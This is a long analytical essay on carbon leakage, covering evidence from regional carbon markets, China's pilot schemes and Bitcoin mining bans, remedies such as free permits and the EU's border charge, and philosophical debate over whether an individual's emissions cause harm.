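The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative caps emissions from power stations in a group of northeastern US states. Utilities in these states can also buy electricity from neighbouring states that have no cap. Fell and Maniloff (2018), in *Leakage in regional environmental policy*, used detailed data on generation and transmission to study how power companies responded. Coal-fired generation fell in the capped states, while gas-fired generation rose in neighbouring ones. Some emissions leaked, but the shift could still reduce total emissions across the region because gas produces much less carbon dioxide than coal.

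Gas was also getting cheaper at the time, which makes the scheme's effect harder to measure. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that low gas prices did more than the cap to increase the use of gas. Maguire and Munasib compared the capped states with a weighted combination of other states chosen to resemble them. They found that the scheme reduced emissions from coal but not total emissions from electricity, and that there was some leakage to neighbouring states. If the total cut in the capped states was close to zero, a leakage rate would mean very little, because it is calculated by dividing by that cut.

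Lo Prete, Tyagi and Hohl (2018) found that California's carbon market reduced gas-fired generation in the state and increased coal-fired generation, which is dirtier, elsewhere in the western United States. They put the observed leakage rate at about 70%, higher than the 45% an earlier model had predicted.

### Investment and China's pilot schemes

Chen and colleagues consider investment the main route by which competition has caused leakage. The European evidence for this is modest. Among Italian manufacturers, the EU's scheme had a small effect on the number of new foreign subsidiaries and a larger effect on production in foreign subsidiaries. A study of German multinationals found no significant effect overall. According to Kuusi and Wang, the few German firms that did move some production abroad were not in energy-intensive industries, so they may have shifted few emissions.

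The effects in China look stronger. Before it had a national carbon market, China ran pilot schemes in several cities and provinces. Companies in the pilot areas set up more subsidiaries in other parts of China and abroad, and the increase was detectable within about three years. Two further studies found that regulated companies shifted emissions to unregulated companies with the same owner. These effects appeared at an average carbon price of only about $5 a tonne.

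It is probably easier to move production to another Chinese province than to another country, which may be one reason the pilots leaked more than the EU's scheme. But regional schemes don't always leak. In Tokyo and neighbouring Saitama, companies under local carbon markets reduced emissions at their unregulated sites too, perhaps because they used the same energy-saving methods everywhere.

The investment studies mostly count subsidiaries or the value of investments. Their large pooled effect is good evidence that carbon markets influence where companies invest, but it doesn't show how many tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions moved with the investment, because a new subsidiary could be a cement works or a sales office. Some of the foreign investment may also be due to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of overseas infrastructure projects, which was making it cheaper and safer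 for Chinese companies to invest abroad.

### Why predictions and observations differ

Free permits are one reason why European studies have found so little leakage, since a company that receives them for producing in Europe has less reason to leave. The EU gave them to industries with high carbon costs or a lot of foreign trade. According to CE Delft (2021), a Dutch research consultancy, about 60% of manufacturing and mining sectors had qualified by the end of 2009, and these accounted for 95% of emissions. However, one study that compared industries just above and below the threshold for free permits found no large difference in their trade, so the permits may have mattered less than governments hoped.

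Carbon was also cheap for much of the period. The price of an EU permit fell from about €24 in 2008 to €4 in 2013, but was around €80 by January 2022. The main studies of trade and multinationals use European data that end in 2018 or earlier, so they can't show what happens when companies pay €80 a tonne and get few free permits. Low prices aren't the whole explanation, though, because there was leakage from the Chinese pilots at $5.

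Relocation is expensive too. Wang notes that heavy industries often have high transport costs and large investments in existing plants, and benefit from being close to suppliers and customers. These costs may only delay a move until the existing plant wears out, and a seven-year study could easily miss the move.

The most important difference is that ex-post studies usually cannot detect leakage through fuel prices. Suppose European climate policy makes coal 1% cheaper around the world, and factories outside Europe burn more of it. A researcher who compares the foreign plants of regulated and unregulated companies will see the same increase in both groups, and so will find no leakage even though emissions have risen. Studies of trade have a similar problem, because a factory in India that burns more coal to supply Indian customers does not change Europe's imports.

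This omission could be large. Böning and colleagues cite a European Commission estimate of about 8% leakage, most of it from fuel demand rebounding outside the EU. For the United States, Chen and colleagues describe a model in which 42% of the cut leaks, or possibly more than 100% after counting higher coal exports and gas production.

Ex-post studies can also miss reductions. If European companies develop a cleaner way to make cement and the whole world adopts it, emissions will fall in the comparison group too. Chen and colleagues found no ex-post studies of this effect to include in their review. The small effects in European data are therefore good evidence that carbon prices did not drive much production abroad in those years, but they do not establish that total leakage was small.

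### Bitcoin mining after a ban

Bitcoin mining can move much more easily than an industry whose equipment doesn't fit in a shipping container. Miners use specialised computers to compete for new coins, which they win by adding transactions to the currency's public record. China, then one of the largest centres of mining, banned it in 2021. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (Ibañez, Ladda and colleagues, 2024) describes the move of much of this activity to nearby Kazakhstan, where electricity was cheap and the rules were looser. Kazakhstan became the world's second-largest Bitcoin mining country, and the extra demand for electricity contributed to power cuts.

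Bitcoin mining is especially prone to this kind of leakage because the network issues the same number of new coins however many machines are mining. Suppose 100 identical machines share 100 coins a day, so each earns one. If a ban switches off 40 of them, the remaining 60 earn about 1.67 coins each. Mining is now more profitable everywhere else, so if the price of bitcoin and the cost of mining stay the same, people will add machines there until there are about 100 again. These could include the machines that the ban made idle.

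Ibañez and colleagues take three conditions for high leakage from a 2014 report by the consultancies Vivid Economics and Ecofys:

- The regulated industry faces aggressive foreign competitors.
- Customers can't tell its product from foreign versions.
- Customers are sensitive to price, so firms can't easily pass on their costs.

Bitcoin clearly meets the first two. Miners can't pass their costs on to buyers, even though buyers are not especially sensitive to price, because mining less would not make bitcoin scarcer. Energy makes up about half of miners' expenses, far more than in most industries, so small differences in electricity prices can decide where they operate.

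Whether a ban raises or lowers emissions then depends on where the miners get their electricity. Ibañez and colleagues simulated bans in different countries, assuming that the banned mining would move to other countries in proportion to how much mining each already had. A ban in Canada, which has a lot of hydroelectric and nuclear power, would raise Bitcoin's emissions by about 5.6%. A ban in Kazakhstan, which relies heavily on fossil fuels, would lower them by about 7.6%.

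The simulation assumes that all banned mining moves, so these figures are not evidence that it does. The Chinese ban was incomplete, and Ibañez and colleagues assume that China still had 15% of the world's mining in 2022. Kazakhstan's experience does show that computing can cross a border within months, whereas a new steelworks takes years to build.

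## What reduces leakage, and do other countries follow?

Governments have mostly tried to reduce leakage by protecting their heavy industries from foreign competitors with free emissions permits or a charge on imports. Neither measure does much to reduce leakage through cheaper fuel. Leakage falls further when more countries cut their emissions, so it matters whether one country's cuts encourage others to follow or allow them to do less.

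### Free permits

The steelmaker in the earlier example needs two permits for each tonne of steel, which at €60 each add €120 to its cost. If the government gives it 1.8 of those permits, it has to buy only 0.2, for €12, and its foreign rivals lose most of their advantage. The steelmaker still has a reason to become cleaner, because if it reduces its emissions to 1.5 tonnes per tonne of steel, it can sell the 0.3 permits left over for €18.

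Economists call these permits output-based because a firm gets more of them if it produces more. This link to output keeps production at home. If the steelmaker received the same number of permits whatever it produced, it could sell them and make its steel abroad.

The drawback is that steel stays cheap. A builder who could have used timber or a lighter steel frame pays almost none of the carbon cost, so has little reason to change the design.

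Firms can also profit heavily from free permits. *Europe’s emissions trading system is an ally, not an enemy* (2026), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, cites an estimate that 15 European sectors made windfall profits of €26–46 billion from the EU's scheme between 2008 and 2019. Some firms received more permits than they needed. Others raised their prices as if they had paid for their permits, which suggests that they weren't at much risk of losing customers to foreign competitors.

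Bruegel also points out that industrial emissions fell by less than 9% between 2013 and 2022, while emissions from the energy sector, which had to buy most of its permits, fell by nearly 30%. Industry's free permits probably explain part of this gap, but making steel or cement without emissions is also harder than replacing a coal-fired power station.

One way to limit these costs is to give free permits only to industries that would otherwise move. *Kostenlose CO₂-Zertifikate gezielter einsetzen*, from the German economic research institute ZEW, calls for better targeting. Targeting is difficult because the usual tests of which industries are at risk can miss obstacles to moving, such as high transport costs, according to several studies that Chen and colleagues reviewed.

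### Border carbon adjustments

A border carbon adjustment charges importers the domestic carbon price for the carbon emitted in making their goods. If a foreign steelworks emits 2.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel and the domestic carbon price is €60 per tonne, the importer pays €150 per tonne of steel. Domestic producers can then pay for all their permits without losing their home market to untaxed imports. Builders also pay more for steel, so they still have an incentive to use less of it.

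The charge does not help domestic firms that export. A European steelmaker selling to Brazil still pays for its carbon, while many of its competitors there do not. Foreign firms can also avoid some of the charge without reducing their emissions. A company that owns a clean steelworks and a dirty one can send the clean steel to Europe and sell the dirty steel elsewhere.

The EU's carbon border charge also faces a legal objection. *The Network Effects of the EU Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* (Walczak, Huremović and Rungi, 2025) explains that the charge on the same product depends on how much carbon each country emits in making it. World Trade Organization rules generally forbid a country from treating the same good differently according to which member it comes from. The European Commission replies that it is only making foreign and European producers face the same carbon cost.

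### How much the two remedies help

In the modelling studies that Chen and colleagues analysed, leakage was about 9 percentage points lower when the policy included a border adjustment or output-based support. When the two were estimated separately, border adjustments reduced leakage by about 8 points and output-based support reduced it by 6 to 7. Only the effect of border adjustments was statistically significant. But few of the estimates involved output-based support, so this isn't good evidence that border adjustments work better.

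A model by the economists Christoph Böhringer and Knut Einar Rosendahl compares free permits with a border charge for Europe. Haas (2026), in *EU CBAM could offer less protection to steelmakers than free ETS allowances*, reports that leakage in the model is 28.5% with neither policy, 16.9% with free permits and 16.0% with the border charge. More than half of the leakage therefore remains under either policy, and Böhringer and Rosendahl point to world energy markets as a main reason.

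The remedies differ more in whom they help. In the model, heavy industry in Europe outside Sweden produces 2.6% less under the border charge than it would without climate policy, compared with 1.3% less under free permits. But the border charge costs the economy as a whole less, at 0.17% of real income instead of 0.25%. An industry lobby could therefore prefer free permits, and a finance ministry the border charge.

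### Taxing extraction as well as use

A country can reduce the leakage that occurs through fuel prices by restricting its supply of fuel as well as its demand. In *Optimal Unilateral Carbon Policy* (2021), Samuel Kortum and David Weisbach work out how a group of countries could best combine taxes on extraction, production and consumption.

Their policy starts with a tax on extracting fossil fuel, equal to the harm its carbon does to the world, say €60 per tonne of carbon dioxide the fuel will release. The government then adds a border adjustment at a lower rate, say €40, which importers pay and exporters get back. Fuel users at home therefore pay €40 more than the world price, and domestic producers receive €20 less. A border adjustment of €60 would put the whole tax on users, while no adjustment would put it all on producers.

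The best way to split the tax between fuel use and extraction at home depends on how foreign producers and consumers would respond. Most of it should fall on use if foreign producers would quickly replace any fuel the country stopped extracting, but more should fall on extraction if foreign consumers would quickly burn any fuel it stopped using.

The government also taxes imported goods at the lower rate for the carbon emitted in making them. Exporters of goods get no tax refund, but the government subsidises some exports so that they can displace dirtier foreign production. In Kortum and Weisbach's simulations, simpler combinations of taxes on supply and demand did nearly as well as the full policy, and much better than a tax on only one side. The model assumes that the other countries have no climate policy and do not adopt one in response.

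### Wider coalitions

Wider coalitions reduce the leakage that occurs through fuel prices, as the energy-price formula implies, and leave fewer places for factories to move to. In the studies Chen and colleagues analysed, covering another 10 percentage points of world emissions was associated with leakage nearly 5 percentage points lower. By that estimate, a border adjustment reduces leakage by about as much as adding countries that produce another 16% of world emissions. The new members would also cut their own emissions, whereas a border adjustment does not guarantee that countries outside the coalition will cut theirs.

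Some countries reduce leakage more than others when they join a climate coalition. Chen and colleagues cite a model in which leakage through competition falls from 28% to 3% if China joins the EU's efforts, because China has a huge market and energy-intensive industry. They also cite a finding that including fuel exporters is crucial for limiting leakage through energy prices. Both results come from models rather than observations of coalitions that grew.

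### The EU's border charge in late 2026

The main test of a border charge is the EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM), which applies to steel, cement, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen. Importers have had to report emissions since October 2023, and the charge has been in force since January 2026. *A guide to the EU CBAM* (Neder, 2026) describes CBAM as a replacement for free permits, which the EU plans to phase out by 2034.

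Hardly anyone has paid the EU's carbon border charge yet, because importers cannot buy the certificates for their 2026 imports until February 2027. Their bills will also be small at first, because the EU deducts most of the free permits that a European producer would have received.

On 1 December 2026, EU governments and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to extend the EU's carbon border levy to 417 products made largely of steel or aluminium from 2028, according to Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026). The agreement, which both institutions still have to adopt formally, also allows temporary exemptions in serious and unforeseen circumstances. Covering such products stops manufacturers from avoiding the charge on steel by importing finished parts. But the Centre for European Reform's *Where extending the EU's carbon border adjustment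 mechanism does* warns that covering finished goods could turn the charge from a remedy for leakage into protection for European industry.

The plan to withdraw free permits is also under pressure. In *EU ETS amendments*, written for the campaign group Sandbag, Neder (2026) objects that the European Commission's July 2026 proposals would increase free permits. Bruegel argues that keeping free permits alongside the charge would protect firms twice and give them less reason to cut emissions.

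The early evidence comes from before anyone had to pay the carbon border charge. The European Commission's 2025 report *on the application of the Regulation on the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* cites a study of Indian steel exporters. Firms about as clean as the EU average, or cleaner, raised their prices by 2–3% and sold about as much as before, while the prices of high-emission firms fell by about 9%. These changes are consistent with buyers preparing for the charge, but they don't show that Indian steelworks emitted less, since buyers may have competed for the cleaner steel that already existed.

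Walczak and colleagues use a model of world trade to estimate what the border charge would do if it covered every industry in the EU's emissions trading system. The carbon emitted in making the EU's direct imports falls by 8.8%. The fall across the whole supply chain is only 5.2%, because European firms switch to inputs that escape the charge but are still made with carbon-intensive materials. Total emissions outside the EU fall by 0.11%. In this model, the charge has little direct effect on the world's emissions, so it could matter more if it persuades other governments to act.

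### Why other governments might do less

The Norwegian economist Michael Hoel gave the best-known argument that unilateral emissions cuts can backfire politically, in *Global Environmental Problems* (1991). He considered how other governments respond when a country cuts more than its own interest requires.

Suppose the other country gains b − β(A + a) from an extra tonne of cuts, where A is the first country's cut, a is its own cut, and β measures how quickly further cuts lose value. Its last tonne of cuts costs it c·a. It keeps cutting until the cost equals the gain:

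b − β(A + a) = c·a, so a = (b − βA) / (β + c)

For every extra tonne the first country cuts, the other country cuts β/(β + c) tonnes less. If β = 1 and c = 3, this offsets a quarter of the extra cut. As long as c is positive, the offset is only partial, so total emissions still fall.

This effect is probably small for carbon dioxide, because one country's cut hardly changes how much damage the next tonne does. β is therefore close to zero, and other governments have almost as much reason to cut as before.

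The second part of Hoel's argument is about bargaining. Suppose each tonne that either of two countries cuts is worth €40 to each of them but costs the country that cuts it €60. Neither will cut alone. If they agree to cut 100 tonnes each, each receives €8,000 in benefits and pays €6,000, for a net gain of €2,000. But if one country has already promised unconditionally to cut its 100 tonnes, the other gets €4,000 in benefits without cutting anything. It would lose €20 on every tonne it cut itself, so it has no reason to sign, and total cuts are 100 tonnes instead of 200.

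This example is more extreme than Hoel's model, in which an early cut weakens a country's position in later negotiations and may raise or lower total emissions. The argument also depends on a deal being available, since the first country lost nothing by cutting early if the other was never going to sign. And because countries set their own targets under the Paris Agreement, there is less direct trading of cuts than in the example.

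Before the 2009 climate summit in Copenhagen, the EU promised to cut its emissions by 20% by 2020. It held back a further cut to bargain with, offering 30% if other rich countries made comparable commitments, but it never moved to the higher target. The unconditional 20% may have left other countries with too little to gain, or they may have refused anyway. We can't tell which from a single case.

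Governments also have a reason to do less because they want factories on their own territory. *Climate Cooperation and Spatial Industrial Relocation* (Martiradonna, 2026) models two governments with this preference. When they act separately, they can choose carbon policies too weak to stop industry from crowding into a few places. If crowded places emit more per unit of output, total emissions then rise even though total production hasn't changed. Governments that cooperate can choose a policy strict enough to prevent this. The model shows how competition for factories could weaken climate policy, but not how often it does.

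### Carbon pricing after the border charge

A border charge gives other governments a financial reason to follow. The EU deducts any carbon price already paid abroad from its charge. If the importer of that foreign steel owes €150 before the deduction and the exporting country charges its steelworks €20 a tonne of carbon dioxide, the exporting country collects €50 and the EU collects €100. If the country raised its price to €60 a tonne, it would keep the whole €150, and its steel would cost no more in Europe than before.

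The EU published detailed rules for these deductions in November 2026. They recognise carbon pricing in Turkey, China, India, South Korea and the United Kingdom, among others, according to *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* (Haas, 2026). Only money that firms have paid counts, so a government gets no credit for free permits. The price must also apply to goods sold at home, so a government cannot keep the revenue by taxing only its exports.

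The European Commission argues that the charge has encouraged carbon pricing. It points out that the number of carbon pricing policies worldwide has risen since the reporting rules began in 2023. It also lists Australia, Canada, Taiwan, the United Kingdom, Brazil and Turkey as considering or introducing their own border measures.

The timing fits, but the Commission is assessing its own policy, and a rising count doesn't show what caused it. China announced in 2015 that it would create a national carbon market covering steel and other heavy industries, six years before the EU proposed its border charge. Turkey is a better example of the charge's influence. The EU is its largest export market, and Turkey studied emissions trading for years but passed a climate law providing for a carbon market only in 2025. The charge probably influenced the timing and design of some of these policies, but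 it is much less certain that it explains the worldwide trend.

The United Kingdom has gone further by planning its own border charge and agreeing to link with the EU. Haas (2026), in *UK Steel urges government to reverse early CBAM exemption for EU steel*, reports that the UK will exempt EU steel from its charge a year before the EU exempts British steel. The British steel industry wants the government to reverse this early exemption, which is a small example of Hoel's worry about giving something away before the other side has to.

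Other countries have mainly objected to the EU's carbon border charge. *The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report, 2026) describes repeated complaints from India and South Africa that the EU acted unilaterally, and renewed tension at the COP30 climate summit in Brazil in November 2025. Many developing countries consider it unfair to pay Europe's carbon price while they are still industrialising. But a government can object to the charge and still price carbon, as India does.

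Even where the charge did lead a country to price carbon, this is evidence about the effect of charging imports, not of setting a good example. The EU could put pressure on Turkey because Turkish firms wanted to sell to Europeans. A country with a small market could make the same emissions cuts without having that influence.

### Cheap solar power

Solar power is stronger evidence that one country's effort can reduce emissions elsewhere. In 2000 Germany began guaranteeing owners of solar panels a high price for their electricity for 20 years. This and similar subsidies elsewhere created a large market for panels, which manufacturers, increasingly in China, expanded to supply. Electricity from new solar farms became roughly 90% cheaper between 2009 and 2019. Countries with little interest in climate policy could then build solar farms to save money.

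Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the Causes of Cost Reduction in Photovoltaic Modules*, studied why solar panels became cheaper between 1980 and 2012. Public and private research contributed most to the decline over the whole period, and larger factories became nearly as important after 2001. They conclude that policies to expand the market played a key role, because the prospect of sales led companies to do research and build larger factories.

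In *Demanding Innovation*, Gerarden (2023) modelled competition between solar panel manufacturers and found that a subsidy in one country increases the use of solar power in others, because it gives international firms a reason to invest in cutting costs. This is the negative leakage through technology that Gerlagh and Kuik described, although neither study measures a leakage rate.

There is therefore good evidence that early subsidies made solar power cheaper sooner. It is much less clear how much of the fall in price was due to Germany, because American research, Japanese subsidies and Chinese industrial policy also contributed. Some of the solar electricity met new demand instead of replacing fossil fuels.

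Germany's own emissions are a poor measure of what its solar subsidies achieved. The EU's emissions trading system already limited total emissions from power stations, so when German solar panels replaced coal, a coal plant in another EU country could use the freed permits. Unless regulators lowered the limit, other firms could eventually emit every tonne the panels had saved. The immediate leakage rate could have been close to 100%, but the same subsidies helped make solar power cheap enough for the rest of the world to buy.

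## Is it wrong to emit if one person's emissions change nothing?

A country can cut its emissions by millions of tonnes, even after leakage, but a person who skips a drive saves only a few kilograms of carbon dioxide, which seems too little to affect anyone. For twenty years philosophers have tested this argument mainly on the example of an afternoon's drive for fun.

### The Sunday drive

In *It's Not My Fault* (2005), the American philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong imagines taking a fuel-inefficient sport utility vehicle for a drive on a sunny Sunday, purely for enjoyment. He accepts that climate change is a grave problem and that the United States has a special duty to deal with it, but concludes that the driver breaks no moral obligation.

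*It's Not My Fault* tests the principles that might condemn the drive one by one, often by applying them to other cases. One principle is that we must not do what would be disastrous if everyone did it. But it would be disastrous if nobody had children, and a person who chooses not to have any does nothing wrong. Another is that we must not do what ought to be illegal. Sinnott-Armstrong thinks the government should raise the tax on petrol, but that doesn't oblige him to send the treasury the difference.

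The most important candidate is the harm principle, which forbids acts that harm others. Sinnott-Armstrong argues that the drive harms nobody. Climate change will happen whether or not he drives, so his drive isn't necessary for it. It would not happen if he were the only driver, so his drive isn't sufficient either. He compares the drive to pouring a quart of water into a river that is already in flood.

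Sinnott-Armstrong admits that an act can sometimes cause harm without being necessary or sufficient for it. Suppose five people are pushing a car off a cliff with someone trapped inside, and three would be enough. A sixth person who joins in also causes the death. He argues that this is because the sixth person intends the harm and is doing something unusual. He says we also look for what is unusual when we blame a fire on the match rather than the oxygen, which is always there. Neither condition applies to a Sunday driver, who is doing something ordinary and doesn't intend to warm the planet.

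This explanation is the weakest part of the argument. *Don't Join the Joyride* (Skjerve and Lavik, 2019) describes a man called Arthur who hates humanity and runs a large petrol engine in his garden every Sunday to damage the climate. His behaviour is unusual and malicious, but if he emits as much as the joyrider, he can't be causing climate change while the joyrider is not. Arthur's intentions may affect how much we blame him, but they don't change the effect of his emissions.

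Sinnott-Armstrong thinks individuals have a duty to press their governments to act. A government ought to repair an unsafe bridge. If it doesn't, citizens don't have to fill the cracks themselves, but they should demand the repair. He would rather people enjoyed their Sunday drives while campaigning to outlaw them than stayed at home and did nothing political. He agrees that it is morally better not to waste petrol, but denies that it is obligatory.

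But a single letter or vote rarely changes what a government does, so the smallness argument also counts against the political duty. Sinnott-Armstrong could reply that a vote has a small chance of deciding something very important. He would then have to consider whether a single drive has a small chance of doing something very bad.

### Estimates of expected harm

Suppose a man dumps toxic waste near a town. It will probably never reach the water supply, but many people will suffer if it does. In *Climate harms*, Cullity (2019) uses this case to show that an act can be wrong because of the risk it creates, even if nobody gets hurt. The expected harm of an act is the size of the harm it might do, multiplied by the probability of that harm. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing ten people is an expected harm of one hundredth of a death.

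In 2011 the philosopher John Nolt estimated that the average American's lifetime emissions will kill or seriously harm two people. The average American is responsible for about one two-billionth of global emissions, and Nolt supposed that global emissions would seriously harm about four billion people over the next thousand years, or 4% of everyone alive in that time. Cullity objects that Nolt gave no argument for the 4%.

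Cullity starts instead from estimates that climate change killed 150,000 people in 2000 and 300,000 in 2010. He assumes that annual deaths keep rising in line with temperature, reach 540,000 when warming stops at 1.8°C, and stay at that level for 1,000 years. A two-billionth of those 540 million deaths is about a quarter of a death. The same method gives about 290 cases in which someone needs emergency aid or suffers serious damage to their livelihood.

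The projection is crude because it extends two early estimates over a thousand years. Cullity thinks the result is too low, since the original figures left out many kinds of harm and the second degree of warming will probably do more damage than the first. On the other hand, he deliberately makes no allowance for future people removing carbon dioxide from the air, because someone who creates a danger can't excuse it by saying that others might remove it.

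John Broome's book *Climate Matters* (2012) estimates that the emissions from a normal life in a rich country take away more than six months of healthy life. If each death takes away 40 years of life, Cullity's quarter of a death amounts to ten years, about twenty times Broome's figure. In *The Mortality Cost of Carbon* (2021), the economist Daniel Bressler added deaths from heat to a standard model of the climate and the economy. He estimated that every 4,434 tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 would cause one extra death by 2100. About three and a half Americans emit that much in their lives, so each American would cause 0.29 deaths. This is close to Cullity's figure, though partly by luck, since the estimates cover different periods and causes of death.

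A 25-mile drive emits about 14 kilograms of carbon dioxide. That causes roughly six hours of serious harm to one person on Nolt's estimate, about one 300,000th of a death on Bressler's, and the loss of a few minutes of healthy life on Broome's. The difference matters morally because six hours of serious harm is a lot to impose on a stranger for fun, while the pleasure of a whole afternoon might be worth more than a few minutes of healthy life, if it is fair to weigh one person's pleasure against another person's loss at all.

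Cullity doubts that expected harm is enough to show that an individual's emissions are wrong. Noise makes aggressive people more likely to turn violent, so everyone who adds to the noise in a city creates a tiny risk of an assault. But the assailant is far more responsible for the assault than the people who made the noise. Similarly, governments that refuse to act on climate change, and the injustices that keep some people poor and vulnerable, are responsible for much of the harm that emissions do. Cullity thinks this reduces but doesn't eliminate what others can demand of a single driver.

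### Thresholds and slack

A drive can have expected harm even if most drives make no difference to anyone. The American philosopher Shelly Kagan gave the best-known explanation in 2011. Suppose a shop buys chickens in crates of 25 and orders a new crate each time it has sold 25. One customer in 25 triggers an order, which causes 25 more chickens to die, and the other customers' purchases have no effect on how many die. A customer who doesn't know how many the shop has sold has a 1/25 chance of causing 25 deaths, so the expected effect of buying a chicken is one dead chicken.

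The same reasoning works for emissions. Suppose that every million tonnes of carbon dioxide brings one more heatwave, which kills 200 people. A drive that adds 0.014 tonnes has about a one-in-71-million chance of triggering the heatwave, so it causes about 1/357,000 of a death in expectation. Dividing the 200 deaths equally over the million tonnes gives the drive the same share. If the threshold were ten million tonnes and the heatwave killed 2,000, the drive would be a tenth as likely to trigger it but would do ten times as much harm if it did, so the expected harm would be the same.

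In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences response*, Budolfson (2018) argues against Kagan and others who reason this way. He objects that real systems often have slack, which absorbs small changes. A shop might order a crate of chickens every morning and throw away whatever it doesn't sell. Suppose it sells between 20 and 25 chickens on most days, and the manager would cut the order only if sales fell below 15. A customer who gives up chicken then has almost no chance of changing the order. On average, about one chicken is still killed for each one bought, but the expected effect of this customer's choice is close to zero.

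Budolfson calls the mistake the "Average Effects Fallacy" in an earlier manuscript, *Collective Action, Climate Change, and the Ethical Significance of Futility*. In his example, hundreds of people leaving a stadium cross the road in front of an ambulance, and the patient inside dies because of the delay. Together they do great harm, so the average harm per crossing is large. But someone who crosses in the middle of the crowd, and could not have persuaded the others to stop, doesn't delay the ambulance at all.

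Budolfson is right that the average effect of an act can be a bad guide to the effect of doing it once more, but it is a much better guide for emitting carbon dioxide than for buying chicken. Long-term warming is roughly proportional to total emissions, and the atmosphere has no equivalent of a manager who ignores small changes in sales. The oceans and forests absorb part of each tonne, which reduces the effect of a drive but doesn't eliminate it.

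The economy offsets part of the driver's saving when she stays at home, because other people burn some of the fuel she would have used. At the 29% leakage rate in the earlier example, her drive would raise global emissions by 71% of its exhaust emissions. If she saves electricity under a fixed cap on emissions from power stations, the immediate effect on total emissions could be close to zero, as it was for Germany's solar panels. The expected harm of an act therefore depends partly on which rules apply to it.

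Budolfson also has an objection about tipping points. If a drive pushed the climate past one, somebody else's emissions would have done so almost immediately anyway, because billions of people are emitting all the time. At most, the driver brings a catastrophe forward by a fraction of a second. For this reason he thinks a drive is unlike a vote, which has a real chance of deciding an election.

Cullity replies by comparing the yearly harm if warming peaked at 2°C with the greater harm if it peaked at 5°C. We can get from 2°C to 5°C in steps of a billionth of a degree. If none of the steps made a difference, 5°C would be no worse than 2°C, so some of them must. This seems to me the better argument. The people who would have crossed the tipping point a moment later still emit just as much when the driver crosses it first. Apart from leakage, the total is 14 kilograms higher from then on, and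 those extra kilograms could take it past a later threshold.

If that is right, voting and driving are more alike than Budolfson allows, so Sinnott-Armstrong cannot rely on small chances to defend the political duty while dismissing them for the drive.

### Is climate harm emergent?

*What's Wrong with Joyguzzling?* (Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2018) defends the drive differently, by arguing that dangerous climate change is emergent, meaning that large quantities of greenhouse gas cause it but the small quantities that make them up do not cause small parts of it. Similarly, a molecule of oil is not slightly slimy even though oil is slimy, and plucking one hair doesn't make anyone bald even though plucking all of them does.

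The hair is a better example than the oil because the question is whether the gas from one drive can add to the danger when there is already a lot of gas in the air. The hair example suggests that even then one more addition never matters. The oil example is about a single molecule, which isn't slimy by itself, and nobody thinks the gas from one drive would be dangerous by itself in a clean atmosphere either.

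Vance (2025), in *Against Sinnott-Armstrong*, finds this convincing and supports it with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A thousand torturers each turn a dial once, raising the current through their victim by too little for him to feel. By the end he is in agony. If he can never feel the difference between one setting and the next, no single torturer seems to have hurt him. Vance quotes Julia Nefsky, who says that such cases have no tipping point because the boundary between one outcome and the next is vague.

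The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replies in a blog post, *Emergence and Incremental Impact* (2020), that emergence doesn't stop single additions from mattering. Water needs at least 275 molecules to form the crystal structure of ice, so the 275th can make the difference between ice and no ice. Chappell also takes Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong's example of oil in an engine and imagines running the engine repeatedly, with one more molecule of oil each time. The engine fails with too little oil and survives with enough, so there must be a first run in which it survives. Unlike baldness, which has no exact threshold because the word "bald" is vague, engine failure doesn't depend on how we use a word.

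Cullity makes a similar point about deaths. A person either dies in a heatwave or doesn't. If a hotter world has more of these deaths than a cooler one, and we add the gas a little at a time, then some addition must be the first to cause an extra death. I think this defeats the emergence argument as a general defence of the drive. The argument may still apply to harms that increase gradually, such as pain or tiredness, but anyone who thinks climate change kills people must accept that some of its harm isn't gradual.

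The same point limits another of Budolfson's objections. He imagines 10,000 men about to be tortured, and asks whether we should make each man's pain imperceptibly worse or torture one more man. We should obviously choose the imperceptible increases, even if they add up to slightly more pain in total. So tiny harms to many people can be less bad than an equal amount of harm to one person. But a drive that could trigger a heatwave has a tiny chance of killing someone, rather than harming many people imperceptibly.

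Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong add that if even the smallest harms made emissions wrong, we would have to give up cooked food and warm water. Skjerve and Lavik answer that small harms need only small justifications. It is wrong to pinch someone's finger for no reason, even if the pain lasts only a second. The benefit of a hot meal far outweighs the harm from its emissions, but someone who wants a pleasant Sunday can go for a walk or drive an electric car instead.

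### Broome on unstable weather

Broome (2019), in *Against Denialism*, argues that one person's emissions may do harm and certainly do expected harm. He thinks his opponents forget how unstable the atmosphere is. A small disturbance grows, so if you go for a drive, the world's weather in a few decades will be entirely different from what it would have been had you stayed at home. Typhoons will form in different places and cholera will break out in different towns, so your drive will cause some deaths and prevent others.

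You can't know whether the result will be good or bad. Broome thinks the chances are about equal, but that the extra carbon dioxide makes harm slightly more likely. He measures the expected harm with the social cost of carbon, economists' estimate of the damage done by emitting one more tonne.

Cullity is less sure about the weather, since some experts believe that small disturbances usually fade away and only occasionally grow into storms. He points out that this hardly matters morally, because the expected harm depends on the overall relation between emissions and deaths. A drive that rarely changes the weather can have the same expected harm as one that always does.

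Bakshi (2023), in *Against Broome's "Against Denialism"*, raises several objections to Broome's argument. One is that breathing also releases carbon dioxide and stirs the air, so the argument would imply that we should skip a breath whenever we can. Another is that staying at home also changes the weather, so driving and not driving would both be wrong.

Neither objection seems strong. The carbon we breathe out was in the air until recently, when plants absorbed it and became our food. Bakshi says that Broome cannot use this reply because only expected harm matters to him, but whether an act adds carbon to the air affects its expected harm. Staying at home also reshuffles the weather, but Broome only has to compare the two choices, and staying at home doesn't add the 14 kilograms that make harm slightly more likely than benefit.

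Bakshi's objection to the social cost of carbon is better. One influential model calculates this cost by adding a billion tonnes of carbon and dividing the extra damage by a billion. Opponents of Broome can accept that a billion tonnes does harm and still deny that one tonne does a billionth of it. But if we add the billion tonnes one at a time, their effects must sum to the total damage. Some tonnes may do no damage and others a great deal, but a person who has no idea which kind hers is should expect it to do the average amount.

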